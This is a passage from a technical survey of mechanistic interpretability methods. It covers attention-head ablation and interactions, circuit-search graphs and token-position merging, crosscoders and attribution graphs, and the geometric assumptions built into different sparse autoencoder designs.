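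Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX, their method for finding interactions, to the attention heads of a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They studied 96 heads at a time, from the first three layers, three middle layers or the last three. For each group, they kept a random selection of heads and set the rest to zero, 5,000 times, recording the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about US history each time. They used the results to choose which heads to prune, then tested the pruned models on the remaining 111 questions. Pruning with ProxySPEX preserved more accuracy than pruning with an additive fit at every level they tried. In deeper layers, interactions accounted for a larger share of the variation, especially interactions between heads in the same layer.

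Some of that interaction may come from the experiment itself. After removing heads, Butler and colleagues scaled up the layer's remaining output to compensate, doubling it if half the heads were missing. Removing one head therefore amplifies all the others in its layer, which makes their effects depend on each other. But they did this in all three groups of layers, so it doesn't readily explain why the interactions grew with depth.

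### Zeros, averages and eight first-layer heads

In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) tested whether a group of heads matters more than its members do separately. They studied how the language model Pythia-1B predicts the closing bracket in strings such as "( [ ] )". One of their measures, the contrast, is the model's score for the correct closing bracket minus its score for an incorrect one. At the end of training, they removed all eight first-layer heads together, once by setting the heads' outputs to zero and once by replacing those outputs with their average at each position.

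| Inputs | Normal contrast | Drop with zeros | Drop with averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial bracket strings | 3.56 | 1.78 (50%) | 0.14 (3.9%) |
| Brackets in natural text | 13.16 | 2.28 (17%) | 1.69 (12.8%) |

On artificial strings, the same eight heads account for half of the contrast or for almost none of it, depending on what replaces their output. To see how this can happen, suppose a head always writes 5 in some direction, then adds 1 after a square bracket or subtracts 1 after a round one. If the two brackets are equally common, its average output is 5. Replacing the output with 5 removes only the information about the bracket, while replacing it with zero also removes the constant that later layers depend on.

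Replacing the heads' output with zeros therefore tests whether the network needs that output at all, while replacing it with an average tests whether the network needs the part that varies between inputs. On artificial strings, most of what the eight heads contribute is the same for every string at a given position. A researcher who used only zeros might conclude that the heads keep track of the brackets, but the small drop with averages is evidence against that. On natural text, about three quarters of the drop remains with averages, so the heads' contribution depends much more on the particular text. The natural-text result is based on only 187 brackets, compared with 11,882 in the artificial strings.

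Ji and colleagues also removed the heads at different stages of training, this time using only zeros and artificial strings. The table compares the drop in contrast from removing all eight heads together with the sum of the drops from removing each separately. The last row differs from the 1.78 above because they used a different set of strings.

| Training step | All eight together | Sum of eight single removals |
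|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.15 | −0.27 |
| 8,000 | 1.38 | −0.08 |
| 32,000 | 2.80 | 0.08 |
| 64,000 | 2.79 | 0.70 |
| 143,000 (final) | 1.56 | 1.33 |

At step 32,000, removing the whole group eliminated almost four fifths of the contrast, but tests of single heads would have suggested that the group was irrelevant. Cancellation between helpful and harmful heads alone does not explain this, because the absolute values of the single effects added up to only 0.46. By the end of training, the single effects accounted for 85% of the joint effect. The model's normal contrast was almost the same at both points (3.55 and 3.54), so the heads' greater separability could not have been detected from its performance.

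Because this comparison replaced the heads' outputs with zeros, it does not show what the heads were supplying in one another's place. Each may have done part of the bracket tracking, or they may all have added the same constant, so that later layers still worked without one head's share but not without all eight. Repeating the removals at step 32,000 with average outputs instead of zeros would help distinguish these two explanations.

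### When a head is an adequate unit

A single head is an adequate unit for explaining a behaviour if removing it has a clear effect, and if that effect stays about the same whichever other heads are present. If the claim is that the head carries information about the input, the effect should also persist when an average replaces the head's output. Induction in Pythia-160M comes fairly close to meeting the first condition. In measurements by He et al., one head scored 4.00 for its contribution and the next highest scored 0.89. But they also found a finer unit in the same model that performs induction only for the word "you", and it draws almost equally on that head and another. So a head can be an adequate unit for a broad behaviour but be too coarse, or have the wrong boundaries, for a specific part of it.

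The right unit also depends on the purpose of the explanation. An engineer who wants to shrink a model by deleting heads needs to know what happens when particular heads are missing, so heads are the right units even if they interact strongly. Someone who wants to remove previous-token attention from Bushnaq and colleagues' model would do better to target the query piece that several heads share, since deleting L1H1 would leave the behaviour in other heads.

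Checking a group of heads for interactions need not take much computation. For eight heads, comparing the single removals with one joint removal takes nine ablations, while testing every combination takes 255. If the joint effect differs greatly from the sum of the individual effects, the heads need a joint explanation. A small difference is less conclusive, because interactions with opposite signs can cancel.

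## Layers, positions and the graph in which a circuit is sought

Most claims about attention heads are part of a larger claim about a circuit. To find a circuit, a researcher first draws a graph of the network and then searches it. The search can drop nodes and edges, but it cannot split a node or add a connection that the graph lacks.

### How a circuit search works

Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, use a typical procedure, shown here for the Mary-and-John task:

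1. Choose the nodes. These are usually the attention heads, the MLP layers, the input tokens and the output scores.
2. Choose the edges. Every component writes to the residual stream, so each node can have an edge to any later one. A head has separate inputs for its queries, keys and values, so each earlier node has three edges to it.
3. Score the edges. Replace the value passing along an edge with its value on an altered prompt, such as one with three unrelated names, and measure the change in the gap between the scores for "Mary" and "John".
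4. Prune. Start from the output and repeatedly add the edge with the largest absolute score that leads into a node already in the circuit. Stop at a chosen size, then delete any node that has no path from the input.

Exact scores would require a separate run for every edge, so many searches use an approximation:

score ≈ (value on the altered prompt − value on the normal prompt) · gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the gap changes with the receiving node's input. The approximation can misjudge an edge if replacing its whole value has a very different effect from changing it slightly.

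*CircuitKIT* (2026) collects thirteen search methods in one software library. Before using any of them, a researcher has to choose the graph's nodes, and this choice has a large effect on the graph. The table gives approximate graph sizes for GPT-2 small.

| Nodes | Edges | What one node combines |
|---|---|---|
| Whole attention and MLP layers | 325 | All heads or neurons in the layer |
| Heads and MLP layers | 32,491 | All positions in the text |
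| Heads and MLP layers at each position | about 593,000 on Mary-and-John prompts | All the jobs a head or layer does at that position |
| Neurons | about 623 million between MLP layers alone | All the concepts the neuron responds to |

A large node can hide effects that cancel. If one head raises the score for "Mary" by 0.4 and another head in the same layer lowers it by 0.4, a search over layers may drop the layer, while a search over heads keeps both. Smaller nodes can hide effects too. If two heads in a layer can substitute for each other, a search over heads may drop both, while a search over layers keeps the layer.

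### Merging token positions

Automatic searches usually give each head a single node for the whole text and add up each edge's scores over all positions. Haklay and colleagues point out that this can mislead in two ways. An edge that scores +5 at one position and −5 at another totals 0, so it looks unimportant. An edge that scores 1 at each of twelve positions totals 12, so it ranks above an edge that scores 10 at a single position.

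To find out how much this matters, they ranked the edges of GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task in three ways. The baseline added up absolute scores, so scores could not cancel. The second added up signed scores over the positions in each prompt, and the third used only the largest absolute score in each prompt. The table shows what share of the top edges differed from the baseline. The controls show how much the list changed when they applied the same method to different sets of prompts.

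| Edges compared | Signed sum | Control | Largest score only | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 17.1% | 3.9% | 17.5% | 3.6% |
| Top 5% | 13.4% | 2.4% | 14.6% | 2.1% |
| Top 10% | 12.1% | 2.3% | 12.4% | 2.2% |

In a graph of 32,491 edges, the top 1% is about 325 edges, and letting scores cancel when positions are merged replaces roughly 55 of them. The list therefore depends on how a researcher merges positions, but this comparison doesn't show which list is best.

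Haklay and colleagues compared circuits found by a position-aware search with merged circuits, which have to keep an edge at every position or at none. The position-aware search gives every node a separate copy at each position and adds edges for the queries, keys and values that connect positions. One test used prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", which the model should continue with a number above 41. The position-aware circuits were about as faithful as the merged ones, with orders of magnitude fewer edges. Much of this reduction probably comes from dropping useless copies of edges that a merged circuit has to keep.

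To separate positions in prompts of different lengths, researchers need a new way to group tokens, since the third token of one prompt may play an unrelated role to the third token of another. Haklay and colleagues divide each prompt into labelled spans and add up the scores within each span. For example, "War" and "Black Plague" both count as the subject. The spans must come in the same order in every prompt, so they separated prompts that name Mary first from those that name John first. To analyze both kinds of prompt together, they would have had to put the two names in the same span.

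They also had a language model design the spans. Working from the text alone, it put all four digits of the starting year in one span. When they also showed it which tokens mattered most to GPT-2, it separated the first two digits from the last two, as the human design did. Compared with this split, the single span produced less faithful circuits at small sizes but more faithful ones at large sizes. On the Mary-and-John task in the larger model Llama-3-8B, the automatic spans did slightly better than the spans people had designed for GPT-2 small. A division of the text that works well for one model may therefore work poorly for another.

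### Concepts that span several layers

Similar problems arise when researchers analyse a network layer by layer. A concept can stay in the residual stream for many layers after the network computes it, and a separate sparse autoencoder for each layer will find it again.

*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three concepts and five layers. Two concepts are present in every layer, and the network combines them into a third, which is present in the last three layers. Separate autoencoders for each layer would need 2 × 5 + 3 = 13 latents in total, where a latent is one entry of an autoencoder's dictionary together with its activation. Most of the arrows between these latents would show only that a concept persists from one layer to the next.

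Sometimes no single layer contains the whole computation. Lindsey and colleagues describe two neighbouring MLP layers as almost parallel branches, because both add their outputs to the residual stream, though the earlier one can also influence the later one. If a network has more layers than a computation has steps, it could spread one step over two layers.

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) built a small network to study this case. It receives 100 numbers, most of them zero. For each number *x* it must output *x* + ReLU(*x*), where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The network has only 50 neurons, 25 in each of two MLP layers.

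For every neuron and function, Braun and colleagues multiplied how strongly the neuron reads the input number by how strongly it affects the matching output. Neurons in both layers contributed heavily to individual functions, so analyzing either layer alone would have found only part of each computation.

They then split the network's weights into a sum of components, each of which could span both layers. The training favoured simple components and using as few as possible for any input. It found components that closely matched single functions and used neurons in both layers, but more components mixed two functions than when all 50 neurons were in one layer. The method still slightly favours single layers because it measures the complexity of each weight matrix separately, so a computation may count as more complex when it spans two layers.

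The task determines what this network should compute, but not how. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) repeated the experiment with an improved method and added a network with 51 neurons in three layers for computing 102 functions. In the weights that read from the residual stream, it again found components for single functions that spanned all the layers. But the weights that write back to the stream formed one large component, which also spanned all the layers and was active for every input. In the one-layer network, the earlier method had split these output weights into about 100 pieces, which the later paper describes as a mistake caused by a poorly chosen setting. The results for two and three layers also varied with the random seed.

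*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* questions whether the one-layer network computes 100 functions with 50 neurons. It found that the network's better-than-expected performance disappeared when the residual stream didn't mix the inputs. The two-layer network has the same task and kind of residual stream, so the criticism probably applies to it too. But the criticism doesn't contradict the finding that neurons in both layers contribute to the same outputs.

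### Crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that reads and reconstructs several layers at once. It computes a single set of latent activations from all the layers:

f = ReLU( Σ Wˡ aˡ + b )

Here aˡ is the activation vector at layer *l*, Wˡ is a matrix of learned weights for that layer, and *b* is a learned constant. The crosscoder then uses *f* to reconstruct each layer separately. A latent can therefore have a different direction at each layer and still count as one unit. In the example with three concepts, an ideal crosscoder needs three latents instead of thirteen.

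Lindsey and colleagues compared a crosscoder with 18 separate autoencoders on an 18-layer language model. With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a much lower loss, a combined measure of reconstruction error and sparsity. This indicates that the layers share a lot of structure. However, at large training budgets the crosscoder needed about twice as much computation to reach the same loss.

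Most of its latents were strongest at one layer, and many faded gradually in the layers before and after. The network may build up a concept over several layers, but Lindsey and colleagues note that it might instead compute the concept in one layer and amplify it in the next. Later evidence suggests that the spread was partly misleading. *fmxcoders* (2026) reports that standard crosscoders spread their reconstruction weights evenly over the layers, but that on average only one or two layers effectively determine a latent's activation. *fmxcoders* reduced the reconstruction error by 25% to 50% by constraining the weights more and randomly hiding layers during training.

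To find circuits, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). A transcoder is a sparse substitute for an MLP layer, trained to reproduce the layer's output from its input. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) explains that transcoders trained layer by layer have the same duplication problem as autoencoders. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the reconstructed MLP output at that layer and every later one. The reconstructed output at layer *l* is the sum of the contributions from all latents at layer *l* or earlier.

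Using a cross-layer transcoder makes explanations shorter. In example graphs for the capital-city analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the average path from input to output was 2.3 steps long with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with ordinary ones. The graph from ordinary transcoders contained a seven-step path made up entirely of latents for Copenhagen, which the cross-layer transcoder replaced with latents in the first layer.

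The shorter graph may also leave out something the model does. In the ordinary graph, the Copenhagen latents activated a latent for Denmark, and the two kinds then reinforced each other. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this interaction. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the cross-layer graph misrepresents the mechanism if the interaction also takes place in the original model.

The advantage of cross-layer transcoders over ordinary ones may also depend on the network and the measure. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that in an image model, they only matched or slightly beat ordinary transcoders at preserving the model's performance. Both kinds did worse when they replaced all the MLP layers at every position.

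### Attribution graphs and frozen attention

Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic used cross-layer transcoders to draw attribution graphs. Each graph describes how a language model produced one output token for one prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active latents, the likely output tokens, and error nodes for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. The weight of an edge is the source's activation times the strength of its connection to the target. The weights of the edges into a latent add up to its total input before the activation threshold.

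The edges can add up in this way only if everything between two latents is linear. Attention is not linear, because a head multiplies the values it collects by an attention pattern that also depends on the text. Ameisen and colleagues therefore record the patterns from a normal run and hold them fixed, so that doubling the values doubles the head's output. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) had already treated attention scores as fixed, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) does the same for a model that processes images as well as text.

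A graph built with fixed attention patterns can show what information moved between positions, but not why the model attended to those positions. For example, one prompt mentions visits to "Aunt Sally" and ends partway through the next sentence, after the word "Aunt". Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku continues it with "Sally". In the attribution graph, latents for the earlier "Sally" lead directly to the output "Sally". But induction heads attend to that earlier name because "Aunt" came just before it. That influence acts through the attention pattern, so the graph has no edge for it.

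The same problem arises with a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter B in the list of options, but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues say this limitation makes their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases.

The gap is harder to notice in another example, where a language model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph shows sensible paths from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", but "National" appears to have almost no influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it matters mainly through attention, but a reader of the graph could easily conclude that the model ignores it.

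### Adding attention back

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, found a way to include attention. They wrote the residual stream at each position as a sum of latents. A head's attention score then becomes a sum over pairs, much as it did when Bushnaq and colleagues split up the query and key weights:

score = Σ aᵢ × M(i, j) × aⱼ + terms involving biases and errors

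Here aᵢ is the activation of latent *i* at the query position, aⱼ is the activation of latent *j* at the key position, and M(i, j) measures how well the head matches them. Each term is how much one pair of latents raised or lowered the attention score. Kamath and colleagues also calculated how much of each edge in the graph passes through each head.

In the "Aunt Sally" example, the heads that carried "Sally" to the end of the prompt responded to latents for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues suppressed the aunt-and-uncle latents on "Sally", but only in the attention calculations of selected heads. Haiku then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts. To get this effect, the researchers had to alter about 3% to 10% of the model's heads, probably because other heads compensated. When they froze the attention patterns of the remaining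 heads, they needed to alter fewer than half as many.

Another example shows why it matters which head carries an edge. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, strong edges came from latents on the word "banana", and the differences between those latents didn't explain the answers. But the edges passed through one set of heads when the colour matched the fruit and another set when it didn't. When Kamath and colleagues replaced "yellow" with "red" in the queries of these heads, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". A graph that combines all heads into one edge would contain the right connection but wouldn't show how the model checks the statement.

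Including attention in the graph required different latents. Information can pass between two distant transcoder latents through many sequences of heads, and their number grows exponentially with the number of layers in between. Kamath and colleagues therefore trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer, so each edge crosses only one layer. This gives up the cross-layer latents and probably brings back many of the duplicates those latents had removed. The steps through MLP layers are also no longer linear, so an explanation may apply only to the prompt under study or very similar ones.

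The method explains attention scores better than the final attention pattern. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so the head may attend to one word mainly because the others scored low. Researchers still have to look for such effects by hand. In the multiple-choice example, Kamath and colleagues found latents for "correct answer" that attracted the heads' attention, but they couldn't work out how the model had computed those latents because tracing back from them led to error nodes.

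### Errors and the substitute model

Error nodes are common because a transcoder never reproduces a network's MLP layers exactly. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLP layers of an 18-layer model with their largest cross-layer transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same on only 50% of test prompts. They excluded prompts that the original model got wrong or answered with high confidence.

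In an attribution graph, researchers add an error node for the part of each MLP output that the graph's features don't reproduce. This correction guarantees that the activations match those of the original model exactly, so the match isn't evidence that the graph shows the right mechanism. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so an explanation can't be traced back past one. When Haiku refused a malware request written in jumbled capital letters, almost all the nodes on the jumbled words were error nodes.

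The graphs also show only active latents. Haiku has latents for "can't answer", which other latents suppress when the model recognises a name. This suppression can be why the model answers a question, but the graph normally omits the suppressed latents.

To test the mechanisms, Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to activations in the substitute model and the original. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. They also measured how much removing one latent affected another in the original model. These effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graphs. The graphs are therefore useful for proposing mechanisms, but long chains of steps need more checking than short ones.

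In their individual case studies, they tested the graphs less strictly. They usually changed whole groups of latents, tried the change at several layers and used the layer with the largest effect. This can confirm that a group of latents pushes the output in the expected direction, but not that a single edge has the correct weight.

### What a circuit claim should state about its graph

An edge can be missing from a circuit because it had little measured effect, because its scores cancelled across positions, or because the researcher pruned it. It can also be missing because the graph could not represent it, as with the influence of "Aunt" on attention. Readers need to know how the researcher defined and searched the graph to tell these cases apart.

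An adequate description of one of Haklay and colleagues' circuits would state that the nodes are the heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small, with separate copies for nine spans of the prompt. It would add that queries, keys and values have separate edges, and that the edge scores are gradient approximations based on prompts with three other names. It would also say that the prompts all name Mary first and that the model answers all of them correctly. Changing any of these choices could produce a different circuit.

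For an attribution graph, the description should also state which parts of the model the researcher held fixed, how much of the explanation ends in error nodes, which edges someone has tested in the original model, and how heavily the researcher pruned the graph. For one acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues reduced the graph from 236 nodes to 27 by changing a single threshold. The completeness score, which measures how much of the input to important nodes the graph accounts for, fell from 0.87 to 0.58.

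## What each sparse autoencoder design assumes about concepts

The nodes of an attribution graph are latents, so the graph depends on the dictionary they come from. Researchers get a dictionary by training a sparse autoencoder or a relative such as a transcoder, and they can choose between several designs. These designs often reconstruct activations about equally well, but each can isolate a concept only if the network arranges that concept's activations in a shape that suits the design.

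### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder receives an activation vector *x*, such as the residual stream at one position. An encoder turns it into a list of latent activations *z*, and a decoder uses them to rebuild the vector:

z = g(Wᵀx + b) and x̂ = Dz + c

Each column of *W* is the direction that one latent reads, and each column of *D* is the direction that it writes. The columns of *D* are the dictionary. There are usually many more latents than dimensions in *x*. The vectors *b* and *c* are learned constants, and *g* is a function that sets most of the activations to zero. Training adjusts all the learned numbers to make this sum small over many activations:

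‖x − x̂‖² + λR(z)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty. *R* is often the sum of the latent activations, and the researcher chooses the weight λ.

The common designs differ mainly in *g*. If three latents have scores of 2, −1 and 0.5 before *g* is applied, ReLU sets the negative score to zero, leaving 2, 0 and 0.5. JumpReLU also sets scores below a learned threshold to zero, so a threshold of 1 leaves 2, 0 and 0. TopK keeps only the *k* largest positive scores, so *k* = 1 also leaves 2, 0 and 0. TopK needs no sparsity penalty, because *k* already limits how many latents can be active.

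### The region in which a latent fires

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that these functions are all built from projections, which replace the list of scores with the nearest list in a fixed set. For ReLU, the set contains every list without negative numbers. For TopK, the lists must also have at most *k* numbers above zero. JumpReLU combines the ReLU projection with a projection onto lists of zeros and ones.

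The set determines the region of activation space in which each latent can fire. For a latent to fire for one concept and nothing else, its region must contain all of that concept's activations and no others. A design that allows only regions of certain shapes therefore assumes that each concept's activations have one of those shapes.

A ReLU latent fires when *w·x + b* is above zero, where *w* is its column of *W*. The region where it fires is everything on one side of a flat boundary (a straight line in two dimensions). JumpReLU latents have the same kind of region. A TopK latent fires only when its score *w·x* is among the *k* highest, so its region also depends on the other latents. Tripling the length of *x* triples every score and leaves the ranking unchanged, so the region is made up of pyramids that widen from a common tip.

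The table lists these assumptions, together with those of SpaDE, a design that Hindupur and colleagues built to avoid both weaknesses.

| Design | Region in which a latent fires | Assumption about concepts | Allows concepts with different numbers of dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | One side of a flat boundary | A flat boundary separates each from the rest | Yes |
| JumpReLU | One side of a flat boundary | A flat boundary separates each from the rest | Yes |
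| TopK | Pyramids with a common tip | They differ in angle | No |
| SpaDE | Patches near a chosen point | They lie at a distance from each other | Yes |

The last column matters because some concepts need only one direction while others need many. TopK allows every input the same number of latents, which may be too many for a simple concept and too few for a complex one.

### Two concepts in the same direction

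Suppose a network represents "warm" at the point (1, 0), "boiling" at (3, 0), and text that doesn't mention temperature at (0, 0). A ReLU latent can isolate "boiling" by firing only when the first coordinate is above 2. No ReLU or JumpReLU latent can isolate "warm", because it lies between the other two points, so any straight line with "warm" on one side has at least one of the others on that side too.

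If TopK measures angles from (0, 0), "warm" and "boiling" activate the same latents because both points lie in the same direction. The activations are three times as strong for "boiling", but a researcher who only checks whether a latent fires will miss the distinction. Many TopK implementations first subtract a learned constant from *x*, which changes the point from which angles are measured. All three points would lie at different angles from a point off the line, but the same point has to work for every concept in the dictionary.

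SpaDE gives each latent a prototype *p*, which is a point in activation space, and bases the latent's score on its distance from *x*:

z = sparsemax(−s‖x − p‖²)

Here *s* is a learned scale. Sparsemax replaces the list of scores with the nearest list of non-negative numbers that add up to 1, so distant prototypes get exactly zero. With a prototype at each of the three points and *s* = 2, only the "warm" latent is active when the first coordinate is between 0.75 and 1.875. It is inactive below 0.25 and above 2.125.

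SpaDE has trouble with other shapes, such as two concepts that form long, thin strips side by side. The far ends of one strip are further from each other than from the neighbouring strip, so SpaDE would need many prototypes along each strip, and no single latent would represent either concept.

### Tests on clusters, grammar and photographs

Hindupur and colleagues first tested the designs on six clusters of points in two dimensions, each standing for a concept. The clusters were 60 degrees apart and alternated between distances of 1 and 3 from the centre. The three outer clusters formed the corners of a triangle that enclosed the inner ones, so no straight line could separate an inner cluster from all the others.

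They scored each latent with F1, which combines precision (the share of the points activating the latent that belong to the concept) and recall (the share of the concept's points that activate the latent). The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 for outer clusters but never above 0.5 for inner clusters. A latent that points straight at an inner cluster scores 0.5 because it also fires for the outer clusters on either side, which reduces its precision to one third. A tilted boundary could exclude one of those outer clusters and raise the score to 0.67, so the limit of 0.5 probably also reflects what training tends to find.

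SpaDE scored 1 on both clusters, although it sometimes split a cluster in two. TopK did rather poorly on both, even though the six clusters lie at different angles, as its design assumes. Training can therefore fail to find a suitable region even when one exists. All four designs ended with similar reconstruction errors, so a researcher who compared only the errors would have missed these differences.

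A second test used five clusters with 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK's error fell below 20% of a cluster's variance only when *k* was larger than the number of dimensions in the cluster. The other designs used more latents for the larger clusters and kept their error below 20% for nearly all of them.

The results on trained networks were similar. Hindupur and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on sentences from an artificial grammar and looked for latents that matched parts of speech. SpaDE's best latents scored 1, and ReLU's and JumpReLU's scored lower. On activations from the image network DINOv2, SpaDE had the highest scores for all ten classes of photograph, with perfect scores for French horns and petrol pumps.

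These tests suit SpaDE because every input belonged to exactly one cluster, part of speech or class. Researchers adopted sparse autoencoders mainly to separate concepts that are active at the same time, and Hindupur and colleagues did not test that case. The F1 scores above cover only the best latents for each concept, but SpaDE also did better in a comparison across all latents. On the photographs, latents for different classes often fired together in the other three designs, while in SpaDE only certain pairs did. Hindupur and colleagues present SpaDE as an example of designing for a known shape, not as the best design for every purpose.

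### What several latents can describe together

A concept that no single latent isolates may be easy to describe with two latents. In the temperature example, "warm" is where one latent fires above 0.5 and another fires below 2. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the conditions under which this is possible for the ReLU design. The conditions use the convex hull of a set of points, which in two dimensions is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them.

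- One latent can isolate a concept if the hull of its activations doesn't touch the hull of all other activations.
- A group of latents that must all fire can isolate it if the hull of its activations doesn't touch any other activation.

"Warm" fails the first condition and meets the second. A ring-shaped concept with other activations at its centre fails both, because the ring's hull includes the centre. The conditions show which descriptions are possible when the weights can be chosen freely, but not whether training will find them.

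Zhang and colleagues tested this with a cluster surrounded by others. The best single ReLU latent had an F1 score of 0.405, and seven latents together scored 0.887. With TopK, the score rose from 0.441 for one latent to 0.958 for three. For photographs of tench, a fish, five ReLU latents raised the score from 0.446 to 0.768. The gain was smaller for sentences from one-star reviews, where three latents raised it from 0.541 to 0.590.

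Zhang and colleagues tested 15 concepts, made up of ten image classes and five review ratings. With ReLU latents alone, 13 of the concepts scored best with a combination of several latents. But when both ReLU and TopK latents were included, 12 scored best with a single TopK latent. This is consistent with the case for combinations, because a single TopK latent can match a concept well while still depending on many others. The competition between TopK latents gives each one several boundaries that define where it fires.

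They also examined 36 existing dictionaries for the language model Gemma-2-2B, using tokens labelled by their first letter. For each letter, they took the most selective latent that fired on at least 70% of the tokens starting with that letter. Only 5% of these latents closely matched their letter. The latent for "b" also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", so it may detect the letter near the start of a token. One proposed rule for it had an F1 score of 0.93 on held-out tokens but only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary.

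### Days on a circle

Some concepts take a range of values that form a curve or surface. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in order around a circle, and the months around another. Moving a model's activation along the circle had the predicted effect on its answers to questions such as "Which day comes two days after Monday?"

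The forum post *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* argues that the order of the days is the important finding. The superposition hypothesis describes a collection of directions but does not explain why Tuesday lies between Monday and Wednesday. The post also warns that researchers may have found circles first because two-dimensional shapes are easy to see.

The circle may not be continuous, and a model may not use it for every calculation about dates. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) questions whether activations that fall between weekdays show movement around the circle, since the surrounding text could instead shift all seven days together. According to Goodfire's *a geometric calculator*, Llama 3.1 8B uses circles that represent numbers to find the month six months after August. It converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February.

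A sparse autoencoder can represent the seven days of the week in at least two ways. Suppose the days lie on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at the right. The autoencoder can use two latents, one with an activation of 1 plus the horizontal coordinate and the other with an activation of 1 plus the vertical coordinate. The decoder then subtracts the extra 1s. Neither latent means much alone, since the first has the same activation for Tuesday and Sunday. The autoencoder can also use seven latents that each fire for one day with an activation of 1.

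Both solutions reconstruct the days perfectly. But the activations sum to 2 on average in the first and 1 in the second, so the usual sparsity penalty favours the second, which has seven separate latents. A researcher would then find one latent for each day and could easily miss that the network arranges the days in a circle.

### Spanning a curve or tiling it

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studies this choice for many shapes. In its terms, a dictionary captures a shape if a small, fixed group of latents reconstructs all of it, and tiles the shape if different latents cover different parts. Tiling can be clean, with little overlap, or diluted, with many partly redundant latents active at each point.

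The first experiment used TopK autoencoders trained on mixtures of 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips. With few active latents per input, the autoencoders broke the shapes into pieces. They captured the shapes best with about four active latents, and with more than that the shapes became diluted. The result therefore depended on the number of active latents, which the researcher chooses before training.

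They then trained five designs on activations from Llama 3.1 8B. The designs needed many more latents to reconstruct a shape, such as the range of years or colours, than the shape had dimensions. For years, most dictionaries had some latents that fired every ten years, according to the last digit, and others that carried information about the decade. For the days of the week, the regions reflected each design's assumptions, with flat boundaries in the standard design and angular ones in TopK.

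Tiling could also use up latents that would otherwise represent rarer concepts. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, found that ReLU autoencoders with more latents divided a circle into finer arcs and slightly reduced their total loss. In one simulation, a common curve took up so many latents that a dictionary of 100 million latents represented only 3 million concepts. However, when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the autoencoders did not tile the shape, and extra latents soon stopped reducing the loss. Michaud and colleagues could not say which case is typical of real networks.

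Another approach is to give latents curved regions. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, use latents whose activations are weighted sums of squares:

z = Σ λⱼ(vⱼ·x)²

Here each *vⱼ* is a direction and λⱼ is its weight. The sum of the squared horizontal and vertical coordinates is 1 on the circle of days and 0 at its centre, so one such latent can fire for every day but not at the centre. A group of ReLU latents that must all fire cannot do this. The coordinates within the circle's plane identify the day.

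On the language model Qwen 3.5, latents that combined several squares reconstructed activations better than latents with only one square. But squaring removes the sign, so *x* and −*x* give the same result. If a network represented "hot" and "cold" as opposite directions, these latents could not distinguish them. Dooms and colleagues haven't yet removed the latents to test whether the network depends on the shapes those latents describe.

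### Treating neighbouring tokens as unrelated

All the standard designs make a further assumption about text. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, derive it from the training objective, which adds up a separate sparsity penalty for each token. Minimising error plus a penalty is equivalent to looking for the most probable latents, given certain expectations about them. In that interpretation, the penalties for tokens 1 to *T* correspond to

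P(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ e^(−λR(z₁)) × … × e^(−λR(z_T))

A product of separate terms means that the latents at one token are independent of those at every other token, and that the expected number of active latents is the same at the start of a text as at the end.

Language model activations match neither expectation. Lubana and colleagues found that activations varied in more dimensions later in a text, and that combinations of the previous 500 tokens' activations could account for up to 80% of the variance at a given token. Some of that overlap is automatic, because 500 vectors can reproduce a good part of almost any other vector. But the activations also had more structure over time than an artificial signal whose statistics stayed constant.

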